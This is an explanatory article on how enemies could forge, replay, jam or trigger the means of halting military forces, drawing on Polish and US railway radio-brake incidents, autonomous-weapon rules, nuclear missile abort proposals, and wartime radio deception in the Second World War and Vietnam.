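# Forged stop orders, jamming and backdoors: how an enemy could attack the means of halting military forces

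## What is a military halt mechanism, and how can it be attacked?

A military halt mechanism is any means of making a deployed unit stop, hold fire, return or shut down. The unit may be an infantry company with a radio, a bomber, a missile in flight or a drone that picks its own targets. Commands may need to change after a force has set out because a ceasefire takes effect, a target turns out to be a hospital or a machine starts to behave unexpectedly. But the mechanism is also a weak point. An enemy who learns to work it can disable the force without firing a shot, and this worry has helped to keep recall commands off nuclear missiles. Blocking the mechanism can leave the force fighting after its own government has ordered it to stop.

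### Four routes to a halt

The simplest way to halt a military force is an explicit command to cease operations, called a stand-down order or stop order. Someone with authority sends it by voice, code or data link, and the unit complies. This category also includes commands that destroy or disarm a missile in flight (post-launch destruct).

Many uncrewed systems can also stop without an order. Their makers program them to land, circle or fly home when they lose their controller's signal (known as "lost link") or when satellite navigation gives an implausible position.

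A rule that protects certain people or objects can also trigger a halt. Soldiers may not fire on a surrendering person or a marked ambulance, and a programmer could write the same prohibition into an autonomous weapon, so that it stops attacking when it detects a white flag.

The remaining route is outside the chain of command. A supplier may keep the ability to switch off equipment after selling it, or someone may have hidden a switch, known as a backdoor, in a chip or program without the owner's knowledge.

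### Forging, replaying, triggering and jamming

An attacker can forge a stop order by composing a false one that passes for genuine. The defence is authentication, which checks that the message came from an authorised sender and that nobody altered it. If that check ignores freshness, an attacker can get around it with a replay, which means recording a genuine stop order and transmitting it again at a time they choose. The copy passes every test of origin because the authorised sender composed the original. The receiver can detect the replay only by checking that the message is fresh, meaning that it is recent and has not been used before.

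In a triggering attack, the enemy creates conditions that make the unit halt by itself, without sending it a message. The enemy can cut the communications link with noise, send false satellite signals that shift the unit's computed position (navigation spoofing), raise a white flag in bad faith, or supply the input that activates a hidden switch. Strong codes on the stop order don't prevent this, because the attack doesn't use the stop order.

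Jamming is the transmission of noise or interference so that a receiver cannot read the genuine signal. It keeps a drone flying if the drone halts only on command, because the command never gets through, but it stops a drone that is designed to halt when it loses contact. An enemy may also block an order to cease fire unintentionally, while jamming for ordinary reasons such as disrupting aiming or reporting.

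All of these attacks lead to one of two errors. The first is a false stop, in which a unit halts although no legitimate authority ordered it to, which can lose a battle. The second is a missed stop, in which a unit carries on although a legitimate authority ordered it to halt, which can kill civilians or wreck a truce.

### Why reducing one error tends to increase the other

Suppose a squadron of twelve identical drones is on its way to attack a column of trucks, and the commander can reach the drones over three channels: a satellite, a ground transmitter and a relay aircraft. On each channel, the enemy has a 10 per cent chance of passing off a forged stop order and a 30 per cent chance of jamming a real one. These figures are made up for the arithmetic, and success on one channel doesn't affect the chances on the others. The designers still have to decide how many channels must carry the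 order before a drone halts.

| Rule for halting | False stop, if the enemy forges on all three channels | Missed stop, if the enemy jams all three |
|---|---|---|
| Order on any one channel | 27.1% | 2.7% |
| Order on at least two | 2.8% | 21.6% |
| Order on all three | 0.1% | 65.7% |

Under the loosest rule, the enemy needs only one successful forgery, which has probability 1 − 0.9³, and a genuine order fails only if the enemy blocks all three channels, which has probability 0.3³. Under the strictest rule, the enemy must forge the order on all three channels but can stop a genuine order by blocking any one of them. A commander striking near a city might accept the loosest rule, while an air force that faces skilled forgers might prefer the strictest.

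Better equipment can reduce one error without increasing the other. For example, better codes might cut the chance of forgery on each channel from 10 per cent to 1 per cent without changing the chance of jamming, which would improve every row. But with the same equipment, changing the rule trades one error for the other. So does changing most other settings, such as how long a drone may fly without contact before it turns back.

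The table gives the odds for one drone, but the squadron's twelve drones can't be treated as independent. Identical drones hold the same key and run the same program, so a forgery that works on one will probably work on all. At the middle row's odds of 2.8 per cent, an attack on twelve independent drones would stop a third of a drone on average (12 × 0.028), and the chance of losing all twelve at once would be below one in a billion billion. If the drones share everything, the average is the same, but there is a 2.8 per cent chance of losing the whole squadron at once. Engineers call this correlated failure, in which many units fail together because they share a key, a component, a program or a supplier, and buying more of the same drone does not prevent it.

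Technical failures can also stop trains without any enemy action. In March 2022, electronic traffic control systems failed on the Polish railways and 19 control centres stopped operating, according to *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland*. The railways withdrew 457 trains, and another 1,328 ran late.

### Two railways with unauthenticated brakes

Polish railways also provide the clearest public case of a forged stop order. Locomotives there carry a receiver for an emergency signal called radio-stop, which applies the brakes of trains within range. In late August 2023, unauthorised people sent this signal in several parts of the country. On 26 August it halted trains near Szczecin, and the Russian national anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin followed the stops, according to Brussels Signal's *Polish rail traffic disrupted by rogue radio signal* (2023). Security Affairs'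 *Poland’s authorities investigate a hacking attack on country’s railways* reports that the Szczecin incident affected at least 20 trains. Officials cited in Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) counted nearly 100 trains stopped or delayed over the whole weekend, in at least four regions.

Radio-stop had neither encryption nor authentication, so nobody had to break a code. Security Affairs relays an estimate from the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik that about $30 of ordinary radio equipment would be enough to send the signal. Some analysts therefore objected to calling the incident a cyber-attack, as Radio Gdańsk noted. Security centres that watch computer networks cannot detect a false radio-stop, according to a comment printed in Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions*, because the signal travels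 by radio straight to the locomotive without passing through a network.

The anthem suggested Russian involvement, but anyone could have broadcast it. Police detained two men, and Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) reported that one was a serving police officer, whom his commander suspended. Stanisław Żaryn, the deputy coordinator of Poland's special services, told reporters of the need to "approach this situation calmly". A signal that carries no proof of its sender also gives investigators little evidence. ABW's *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku* describes another case, in which the Polish security agency needed help from four other services to catch one man as he tried to stop another train.

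Abuse of radio-stop, the open radio signal that halts trains, did less harm than the headlines suggested. Industrial Cyber reports several hundred abuses in an ordinary year, most of them hooliganism, and says the signal can neither derail a train nor change its route. A stationary train is usually safe, so misuse mostly causes delay, and an open signal lets staff stop a train without first finding a key when someone is on the track. An army could not justify an open signal this way, because a tank column that halts under fire is a target and a drone that lands on command may land among the enemy.

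The American case is worse in one respect but weaker as evidence. Long freight trains carry a device on the last car that exchanges data with the locomotive by radio and can apply the brakes from the rear on command. It replaced the caboose, according to SecurityWeek. On 10 July 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) disclosed a weakness in this radio link, catalogued as CVE-2025-1727. The link relies on a checksum, a number computed from the message by a fixed formula. A checksum can reveal that static has garbled a message, but it doesn't show who sent it, because a forger can compute the number too. CISA rated the flaw's severity at 8.1 out of 10 and considered an attack simple for someone close enough to reach the device.

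Radio-stop exposes trains only to false stops, but the American link may also expose them to missed stops, and the same missing check allows both. Luczak's *CISA Issues EoT, HoT Device Advisory* quotes the agency's warning that false commands could cause a sudden stop or "induce brake failure". People in Poland did stop trains, whereas CIRCL's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol Weak Authentication* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database run by Luxembourg's computer incident centre, recorded no exploitation of the American flaw when it became public.

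The case also illustrates correlated failure. The weakness lies in a shared protocol, so CISA's list of affected products includes devices from Wabtec, Siemens and DPS Electronics. Buying from all three would have done very little to reduce a railway's risk. Siemens told customers that no software fix was planned and that it could offer no countermeasures for individual products.

### Who requires that weapons be stoppable

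The most detailed public rules come from the US Department of Defense. Its *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, covers both autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human input, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Trained operators must have clear procedures to activate and deactivate the functions of either kind. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or obtain further input from an operator. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, also call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

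The directive repeatedly addresses interference by outsiders. Designers must include cybersecurity and protection against tampering in proportion to the possible consequences of "unauthorized parties" interfering with the weapon. Testing before fielding must account for an adversary's countermeasures, and monitoring afterwards must show that the weapon still resists interference. The glossary's definition of failure includes jamming, spoofing, cyber-attack and infiltration of the supply chain.

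Still, the directive treats the two errors differently. It defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target, and its stated aim is to reduce these to acceptable levels. It has no matching term for a weapon that an enemy has switched off. It addresses that error through the proviso that the weapon must go on "meeting mission objectives", and by clarifying that minimising failure does not mean never engaging targets. It leaves each weapon's designers and reviewers to decide how to balance the two errors.

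This text may soon change. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the January 2023 version as the latest. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum issued on 5 June, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, but the new directive was still not public late that month, according to *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란* in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo.

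The main international forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states that bans or restricts particular weapons. Its expert group on lethal autonomous weapons spent three years on a possible set of rules. In the draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states "should" ensure that such weapons can be deactivated in good time "and/or" carry mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. Because of the "and/or", a state could satisfy the clause with only a timer that disables the weapon after an hour. An enemy would then have no radio command to forge, but the commander would also be unable to stop the weapon before the hour was up.

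The draft contains nothing on interference by unauthorised parties. Its closest provision would prevent the weapon from significantly altering its own mission parameters without human intervention, for instance by learning in the field, but would not protect against an outsider with a transmitter.

The group adopted a final, non-binding text by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026, after last-minute changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes these changes to Russia and the United States, among others. The changes removed references to predictability, reliability and traceability, and to the design and development of weapons. Human Rights Watch does not list the deactivation clause among the deletions, which is weak evidence that it survived. Even so, leaving out design would be a problem, because a secure halt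 mechanism is hard to add to a weapon built without one.

In November the treaty's Seventh Review Conference had to decide what to do with this text. Nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Since the convention works by consensus, any one of them could have blocked the result. Under the compromise of 21 November, the experts have two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

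## Why can nuclear missiles not be recalled after launch?

An American president cannot recall a nuclear missile after launch because the United States has chosen not to equip its missiles to receive a stop order. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) notes that commanders can recall bombers but not missiles, which also lack a self-destruct mechanism for a mistaken launch. The usual explanation is fear that an enemy who learned the order could destroy an American attack in flight. Engineers know how to build a device that destroys a missile on command, since test missiles carry one. The disagreement is over whether a government could keep enemies from obtaining the order, and whether its own officers want it to exist.

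### Bombers without a stop order

Bombers once had the same problem. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at the RAND Corporation in the early 1960s, told The Real News Network that crews were supposed to turn back if they never received an order to attack. But once the authenticated attack order had gone out, there was no authenticated order to reverse it, even though the bombers needed hours to reach the Soviet Union.

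According to Ellsberg, the stated reason was that the Soviets might learn the stop code and use it to halt the attack. Air Force officers told him their real concern was that the president might get cold feet during those hours, or accept a Soviet surrender, and call off an attack they expected to win. Better cryptography would address the stated reason but make the officers' worry worse, because crews could no longer ignore a stop order on the grounds that it might be forged.

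This is Ellsberg's recollection, decades later, of what unnamed officers told him, but some details fit it. Peter George, who wrote the novel behind the film *Dr. Strangelove*, had been a bomber officer in Britain's Royal Air Force. His plot depends on there being no stop order, so Ellsberg infers that British bombers lacked one too. Ellsberg also repeats the finding of Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, that the Air Force had set the code on its Minuteman launch locks to eight zeros. Those locks were meant to prevent launches, not reverse them, but the choice of code suggests the same dislike of controls that could delay an attack.

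### The "dud" objection and test missiles

General Thomas Power, an early head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, opposed any recall or self-destruct device because he said it would let enemy agents "dud" the weapon. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) takes this remark from Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*. Schlosser adds that Strategic Air Command feared the Soviets might detonate all its missiles in midflight. Losing one missile to a forged order would hardly change a nuclear war, but losing the whole force to one stolen secret would be the largest possible case of the correlated failure described in the previous section.

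The military routinely destroys its own missiles in tests. A range safety officer watches the flight and can send a radio signal that sets off explosives on the airframe. *Minuteman III Test Launch Aborted Mid-Flight, Investigation Underway* (Bartz, 2023) reports that the Air Force deliberately ended the flight of an unarmed Minuteman III over the Pacific on 1 November 2023 after an anomaly. These cases show that the explosives and the radio link work, but not that the link would be safe in a war, because a false stop on a test range destroys only one unarmed missile.

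The Navy has looked for an alternative to the radio destruct command on its Trident test missiles. The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy Wants Nuclear Missiles That Self-Destruct Themselves* describes an on-board system that compares the missile's position with a programmed path and destroys the missile if it strays. An enemy would have no command to forge, although the Navy lists jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation among the problems to solve. The system would be little use against a mistaken launch, because a missile fired in error may still follow its programmed path.

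### How Frankel's abort system would work

In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), the University of Pennsylvania physicist Sherman Frankel replied in detail to worries like Power's. He proposed a "destructive action link", named after the permissive action link, an electronic lock that keeps a weapon unusable until someone enters a code.

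The command that owns the missile must first learn of the launch. Sensors near the silo would report it, and early-warning satellites would detect the booster's infrared glow. Cruise missiles glow too faintly for this, so each would carry a small transmitter to signal its launch, after a delay if necessary to hide where it came from. A control centre would then decide whether anyone with authority had ordered the launch. If not, it would send a destruct code by satellite and tell the target country where to watch for the explosion.

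Frankel's destruct code is a random string of 32 ones and zeros, and the missile carries an identical string. He preferred this to an encrypted message meaning "destroy the weapon" because codebreakers can study encrypted messages, but knowing one random number doesn't help them predict the next. If every missile has its own number, an enemy also gains nothing by recording a code and sending it again, because the only missile it works on has already been destroyed.

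The control centre has to change these codes from time to time in case a spy has copied them, and each new code has to travel between missile and centre without an eavesdropper learning it. Frankel's method is a one-time pad, a second random string that both ends already hold. The sender compares the strings position by position, writing 1 where they match and 0 where they differ:

| Step | Six-bit example |
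|---|---|
| New destruct code | 011010 |
| Secret pad | 110110 |
| String sent over the open line | 010011 |
| Sent string compared with the pad again | 011010 |

The last row is the original code. An eavesdropper sees only the third row, which could stand for any of the 64 possible codes, depending on the pad.

The radio link needs surprisingly little power. Frankel placed the relay on a satellite 42,000 kilometres from the Earth's centre and calculated

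P = 100 × kTB × 4πR² ÷ (G × A)

where kTB is the natural noise in the missile's receiver, R is the distance, G is how strongly the satellite's dish concentrates its beam and A is the effective area of the missile's antenna. The factor of 100 makes the signal ten times stronger than the noise, with another factor of ten for losses. He allowed ten minutes to send 50 different codes six times each, with long gaps, which requires only 160 bits per second. At that rate the noise is 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ watts. With a gain of 158 and an antenna area of about 8 square centimetres, the answer is 12 watts, roughly what an LED light bulb draws.

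That figure allows for natural noise but not for a jammer. That omission matters less for an abort than for most stop orders, since the country in the missile's path would want the signal to get through. The ten-minute transmission time is a bigger problem. It is short enough for a land-based missile, which flies for about half an hour. But Mosher (2004), in *Choices For U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, estimated that Trident submarines close to Russia could strike within about ten minutes, so the transmission alone could take up the whole flight.

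Frankel also rejected the cheapest kind of abort, a signal that disarms the warhead, because the target country would still see a missile coming and might retaliate before it landed. He wanted the other side to be able to see the missile destroyed, but admitted that a state could stage a conventional explosion while the warhead flew on. A very small nuclear explosion high above the Earth would be better proof, because satellites could detect its X-rays. But a government already trying to explain an accidental launch would find it hard to order the weapon detonated on purpose.

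### The odds of guessing a destruct code

A string of 32 bits has 2³², or 4,294,967,296, possible values. A computer can run through these quickly, so Frankel would open the receiver only briefly and let it accept only a few attempts. Even if the missile allowed 100 different tries, the chance of a correct guess would be

100 ÷ 4,294,967,296 ≈ 1 in 43 million.

Frankel says only that the chance is much less than one in a million. The slow radio channel also gives some protection. At 160 bits per second, each code takes a fifth of a second, so an enemy could send 3,000 codes in ten minutes. Even if the receiver tested all of them, the enemy's odds would be about 1 in 1.4 million.

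An enemy would attack the whole force at once, which changes the odds. Suppose that 400 missiles, about the number the United States keeps in silos, all receive every guess and each has its own code. With 100 guesses, the enemy would have about a 1 in 107,000 chance of matching a code, and would almost certainly destroy only one missile. If all 400 shared a code, the chance would fall back to 1 in 43 million, but a match would destroy them all. Separate codes are the better choice, and longer ones would reduce both risks to almost nothing. Modern message authentication is stronger still. Frankel has therefore answered Power on the risk of guessing.

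### Stolen codes and the disable code

Frankel accepted that a spy could steal codes rather than guess them, so he proposed dividing them up to limit the risk. Codes held at a missile field would cover only a small part of the force, while codes held higher up would have to be kept in groups at separate hardened sites. He also suggested splitting each code into m pieces, so that a thief would need pieces from two or more places, and making any n of them enough to rebuild it, so that the code would survive the loss of one site.

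As with the radio channels in the previous section, the choice of n involves a trade-off. Requiring more pieces makes the code harder to steal but also harder for the president to assemble. Frankel expected the president to have little trouble assembling it, because an accidental launch would probably happen when no all-out attack was under way and communications still worked. That seems right for an accident in peacetime, but much less so for a mistake during a crisis.

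His last defence is a "disable code", which switches off the missile's abort receiver so that nobody can turn it back on remotely. The control centre would send this code after a deliberate launch, or before it if the decision is final. The missile would then ignore every destruct order, stolen or genuine.

A rogue launcher could make his missile unstoppable by sending the disable code himself. To prevent this, Frankel suggested keeping the disable codes high in the chain of command even when launch codes are held lower down. This creates another weakness, because an enemy may destroy the high command first.

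| Who holds the disable code | A rogue crew launches | Lawful launch, enemy has stolen destruct codes, high command survives | Lawful launch, enemy has stolen destruct codes, high command is dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Centre can abort | Enemy can destroy the missiles | Enemy can destroy the missiles |
| High command only | Centre can abort | High command can protect the missiles | Enemy can destroy the missiles |
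| Launch crews as well | Crew can block the abort | High command or crews can protect the missiles | Crews can protect the missiles |

None of the three arrangements works in every column. Keeping the code with the top leadership is probably the best, since in the last column's scenario the enemy must both steal the codes and kill the leaders before they can send the disable code. But deterrence planners worry about that sort of surprise attack.

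The disable code is also poorly suited to the most plausible kind of mistake. In a 2024 letter to the journal of the Arms Control Association, Matthew Costlow stressed the existing safeguards against unauthorised and accidental launches. von Hippel (2024), in *The Author Responds*, replied that he was worried about an authorised launch on a false warning, because the president would have less than ten minutes to decide whether to fire before incoming missiles landed. An abort would be most valuable in that case, and Frankel thought it would give leaders about 20 more minutes to discover the error. To keep that option, they would have to hold back the disable code, leaving the receivers on their missiles open to anyone who had stolen the destruct codes. They could send the disable code once the attack proved real, but only if they and their transmitters were still working and the enemy neither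 jammed the signal nor used the stolen codes first.

### Does any objection remain?

Frankel concluded that there did not appear to be "any scientific, cryptographic, or logical basis" for rejecting the system on grounds of national security. He is convincing on the cryptography and largely convincing on the radio engineering. But he overstates his case with the word "logical", because any choice of who holds the disable code that removes the risk of theft creates another risk.

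The hardware is another weak point. Random codes offer no protection if someone has tampered with the chip that checks them, and the altered chip could trigger the destruct mechanism without any code. Allen and Levin, who favour an abort link, say their scheme assumes secure and untampered electronics. They point out that Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico makes most of the microelectronics for American nuclear weapons domestically, behind strong physical barriers. That lowers the risk considerably, but it also makes the force depend heavily on one laboratory.

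An abort device might also fail without enemy interference. Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they were extremely uncomfortable with such a device, mainly because it would make weapons more complex and less reliable. (They disliked locks on their weapons even more.) If, for example, the added parts caused one flight in a thousand to fail, a force of 400 would lose less than half a missile on average. Planners could accept that, but they would find it much harder to accept a design fault shared by all 400 missiles.

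McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, told Frankel in 1989 that "The President would want to be told that there is no risk." No honest adviser could say that, and Frankel conceded that no general principle can reduce the risk of espionage to zero. He offered the disable code as the closest he could come to that assurance. Missiles without an abort don't meet Bundy's standard either, because nobody can promise a president that there will never be a mistaken launch. It makes sense to compare these two small risks, but nobody has published good estimates of either.

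Better engineering wouldn't satisfy the officers Ellsberg described, who did not want a president to have second thoughts. Frankel noted a more respectable version of their worry, that a leader who could abort might "play chicken" by launching missiles as a threat and expecting to destroy them in time. He thought this unrealistic given the previous 40 years of nuclear history. But no leader in those years had an abort button, so that history is weak evidence of how a leader with one would behave.

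### The 1971 duty to destroy an errant weapon

Article 2 of the Accidents Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 30 September 1971, requires a country whose nuclear weapon is involved in an accidental or unauthorised incident to immediately make "every effort" to "render harmless or destroy such weapon without its causing damage". Frankel found it remarkable that the United States had signed this and then deployed nothing that could disable or destroy a missile in flight.

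The article gives only limited legal support for an abort device, because it requires each side to try whatever means it has when the accident happens but doesn't expressly require it to build new ones. It may not apply to a president who orders a launch because of a false alarm, since that launch would be authorised. The political argument is better, because each country gains if the other can destroy its own stray missiles. Frankel suggested that the two could share the relay satellites, with each side's secret circuits in a separate package.

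### An abort link for the Sentinel missile

John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, and Peter Levin, who runs a technology company, revived the idea in 2024. They want the Pentagon to include a one-way abort link in Sentinel, the estimated $140 billion programme to replace the Minuteman III. In their view, officials have refused such a link for two generations because they "grossly underestimated" how well engineers can now protect a missile's hardware and software.

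In their timetable, the booster of a land-based missile burns for about five minutes, and the missile then coasts for another 20 to 25. Controllers could reach it by radio throughout that time. When the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, a sheath of hot, electrically charged gas blocks radio for most of the last minute, leaving perhaps a few seconds before detonation in which a satellite could get through. A signal like that of GPS, at about 50 bits per second, would be fast enough, because it could send a code as long as Frankel's in two-thirds of a second.

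Allen and Levin propose loading the codes immediately before launch, so that a spy's older copy would be worthless. The control centre would have to receive the new codes just as quickly. If the codes depend on the missile crew, the abort would also depend on them, and in an unauthorised launch they may be the ones who broke the rules. The article doesn't explain who would load the codes or how the centre would learn them.

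It also does not address Frankel's point about proof. One of its options is to disarm the warhead during descent, but by then the target country would have been watching the missile for many minutes and might already have fired back. An abort in the last few seconds could still save a city, but it might not prevent the war.

### What official reviews have decided

By 1990 Frankel had searched archives and asked former senior officials but found no official study of the question. Soon afterwards, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney chartered a committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, to study safeguards against accidental nuclear war. Its study group considered destruct devices for land- and sea-based missiles, cruise missiles and eventually bombs, according to the *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) from the Nuclear Threat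 Initiative (NTI), an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers. The group arrived at five options: "passive, active enable, active destruct, bi-national and open source".

Large parts of the report are still secret. The committee also examined coded locks for weapons on submarines, and NTI finds compelling evidence that the Pentagon finished adding them to its ballistic missile submarines in 1996 or 1997. NTI finds very little public information about what the committee recommended on destruct devices. The Pentagon accepted a control that acts before launch and has deployed none that acts after it. This suggests that it rejected destruct devices, but the reasons remain classified.

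In 2003, RAND returned to the idea of destroying missiles after launch in a study of ten ways to reduce the danger of accidental or unauthorised use. Mosher's slides on the work listed a mid-flight destruct system among the steps to take within five to seven years, or by 2010. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) paid for the study (Carnegie Endowment, 2003). In NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*, its co-chairs later urged the Biden administration to "reexamine post-launch destruct devices", and NTI worked with Congress to require a new independent review of nuclear safety. Much of the recent pressure to consider these devices therefore comes from NTI, and the studies are less independent of one another than a list of them would suggest.

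NTI reports that the review ended in 2024 with a briefing to Congress, but does not say what the review concluded about destruct devices. The Pentagon does not appear to have publicly answered Allen and Levin either.

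## Have armed forces obeyed false orders from the enemy?

Armed forces have obeyed enemy impostors, although most of the documented cases were local and brief. In the Second World War, German night-fighter pilots reportedly landed early on instructions broadcast from England. In Vietnam, a convoy lost its air support and drove into an ambush after a stranger on the radio claimed that friendly troops were in the target area. Nobody can say how often this works, because undetected tricks leave no record, but the known cases show why people obeyed and how others caught the impostor in time.

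### How Operation Corona worked

By the autumn of 1943, stations all over Germany were broadcasting a running commentary to the night fighters on where the British bombers were and where they seemed to be going. One controller could direct many pilots this way, but an impostor on the same frequency could also reach them all.

The Royal Air Force (RAF) had already tried to drown out German controllers with engine noise, but its airborne transmitters were weak and the Germans raised the power of theirs. Corona began as a plan for a stronger jammer, according to the official Canadian history, *The Crucible of War, 1939-1945*. Its planners then realised that a German voice could be more effective than noise.

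They had some reason to expect that pilots would listen. During a raid on Bochum earlier that autumn, two genuine German controllers had contradicted each other. One insisted that bombs were falling on Bremen and could point to flares and anti-aircraft fire there. The other, who knew only that Bremen was not the target, was much less persuasive. Sir Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, concluded that pilots would obey "the controller giving the most convincing narrative".

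Rugby Radio Station's *Top Secret* sets out the sequence on a typical night:

1. Powerful transmitters at Rugby and Leafield, in central England, stood by during the raid.
2. Listeners at RAF Kingsdown in Kent heard a German controller come on the air and noted his frequency.
3. Engineers at Rugby had less than two minutes to match it. They sent out a weak signal first, so that a checking station could confirm the tuning.
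4. When Kingsdown was ready, Rugby went to high power and a German speaker in Kent began talking to the pilots.

Many of the speakers were German Jews who had escaped to Britain, according to SMU's *Operation Corona*. Besides speaking fluent German, they had to use the right code words and sound as if they knew the German air defences from the inside. The RAF had learned the code words and how the defences worked from three years of eavesdropping.

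Peggy West recalls in *RAF Bomber Command, “Y” Service (B.26 Group)* that the Kingsdown voices used this knowledge to contradict the real controllers' orders and to give false tuning counts so that pilots could not get their radios ready. Sometimes they read poetry or relayed Hitler's speeches to get in the way. They also warned of fog so that pilots would land. This was a clever false stop order because a pilot who ignored a genuine fog warning might later find nowhere to land.

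### Did Corona work?

The RAF first used Corona on the night of 22 October 1943, in a raid on Kassel. An impostor broadcasting from Kent tried to convince the Germans that the main target was Frankfurt, where the RAF had sent a diversion of 36 aircraft, according to the raid diary reproduced by Fred Vogels. When the German controller began to curse, the impostor said, "The Englishman is now swearing." The controller shouted back that he was the one swearing, not the Englishman.

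The British official history includes this exchange, so it probably happened. It is evidence that the controller was angry, but not that a pilot obeyed a false order. The War Illustrated's *Now It Can Be Told!* (1946), which drew on an Air Ministry account, went further, claiming that the raid ended with the German night defences in chaos.

The losses don't support that. The deception lasted only until bombs began to fall on Kassel, when the Germans recognised the real target. They directed 193 fighters there and shot down 43 of the 569 bombers, or 7.6 per cent. Raids of 500 or more aircraft had been losing about 5 per cent on average, and a raid on Kassel less than three weeks earlier, without Corona, had lost 4.4 per cent. Corona didn't prevent the extra losses, though it probably didn't cause them either, because ice and cloud had scattered the bombers and the Germans could track their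 radar emissions.

The best evidence that Corona worked comes from 17 November, when 83 bombers attacked Ludwigshafen. The RAF campaign diary, reproduced in Back to Normandy's *The 405 Sqdn left from Gransden Lodge at 1943-11-18 at 17:30*, states that misleading broadcasts from England made most of the German fighters land early. The RAF lost one aircraft. The next night it sent 395 bombers to Mannheim and Ludwigshafen, German fighters found them, and 23 did not return. According to Rugby Radio Station, Corona was used on every raid from 3 November, so it was presumably in use on both nights.

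The diary gives no source for its claim that pilots obeyed a false order, but it is decent evidence that they did. It is poor evidence that the order saved many bombers, because the loss rate on the good night, one in 83 or 1.2 per cent, was the same as the rate the Canadian history gives for a raid on Stuttgart two weeks before Corona began. R. V. Jones, a scientist who advised the RAF, gave another explanation for the low losses, which was that small raids were over before the German controllers could correct their mistakes.

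Jones's reasoning also applies to stop orders, because a deception needs to last only as long as the operation it protects. In another part of its radio campaign, the RAF reckoned that delaying the fighters by 20 minutes would be a very great advantage. A forged stop order may not need to fool anyone for longer than that.

### How the Germans changed their voices

At first, the German controllers warned their pilots about the other voice, but an impostor can give the same warning. West remembers the Kingsdown speaker telling pilots to ignore the Englishman who was trying to confuse them.

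The Germans then switched to women controllers. According to West, they had shot down a Lancaster bomber carrying a German-speaking radio operator and wrongly assumed that the false voices came from aircraft like it. They knew that the RAF would not send women on raids over Germany. The voices actually came from Kent, and the RAF had German-speaking women ready. *Aspidistra* (2019), a British government history, tells the same story about Operation Dartboard, a related scheme that used a 600-kilowatt transmitter able to change frequency in a fraction of a second. Neither account dates the switch, so it is hard to tell how long it helped the Germans, but it was probably not long if the British women were already waiting.

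Each of these measures failed because the pilots judged the controller by his voice, vocabulary and manner, which anyone who listened for long enough could learn to copy.

Corona's planners also hoped to damage the trust between pilots and their real controllers, which could do more harm than any single false order. A pilot who has been fooled by a false order to stop may ignore the next real one.

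### False radio orders in Vietnam

MACV, the American command in Vietnam, collected about fifteen attempts at impersonation in its *Counterinsurgency Lessons Learned No. 64* (1967). Viet Cong or North Vietnamese operators posed as Americans or their South Vietnamese allies, often using captured or stolen American radios. They prepared by listening to radio traffic. One unit claimed to have intercepted 7,745 of the 7,793 messages sent in its area in September 1966, though it is unclear how it knew the total.

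The clearest case of a false message stopping an attack occurred on 26 March 1967. A convoy in Ninh Thuan had asked for an air strike on a suspected Viet Cong position. Someone came on the radio, identified himself as the local district chief and said friendly troops were in the area. The strike did not go ahead, and the Viet Cong ambushed the convoy. The real district chief had not sent the message, and nobody had asked the caller to prove who he was.

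Other impostors tried to move forces or redirect their fire:

| Date | What the impostor wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 1964 | A helicopter to land at a chosen spot | It flew into an ambush and escaped with 25 hits |
| December 1966 | A patrol to move to a new position | The leader grew suspicious and sent a runner to headquarters, which had given no such order |
| January 1967 | Explosive shells on an area where a patrol was operating | The command post contacted the patrol, which had not asked for them |
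| February 1967 | Artillery to shift its fire onto an American advisory team | The team's senior adviser overheard, checked the map and corrected the order |

These cases cannot give a success rate, because MACV chose them as lessons and admitted that it did not know how many attempts had succeeded. The problem seems to have grown. HistoryNet reports that recorded false messages increased as the war went on. It also reports that in December 1969 American troops near Ben Suc captured an enemy listening unit that had manuals on the weaknesses of American radio procedure.

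False calls to cease fire are the closest match to a forged stop order. During an operation in Binh Dinh province in February 1966, two Viet Cong caught in a crossfire shouted in English that they were friendly. In the same operation, a voice on the radio said, "Cease fire, you are hitting friendly troops", as American-allied artillery was finding the range of a Viet Cong battalion. MACV does not record whether anyone stopped shooting.

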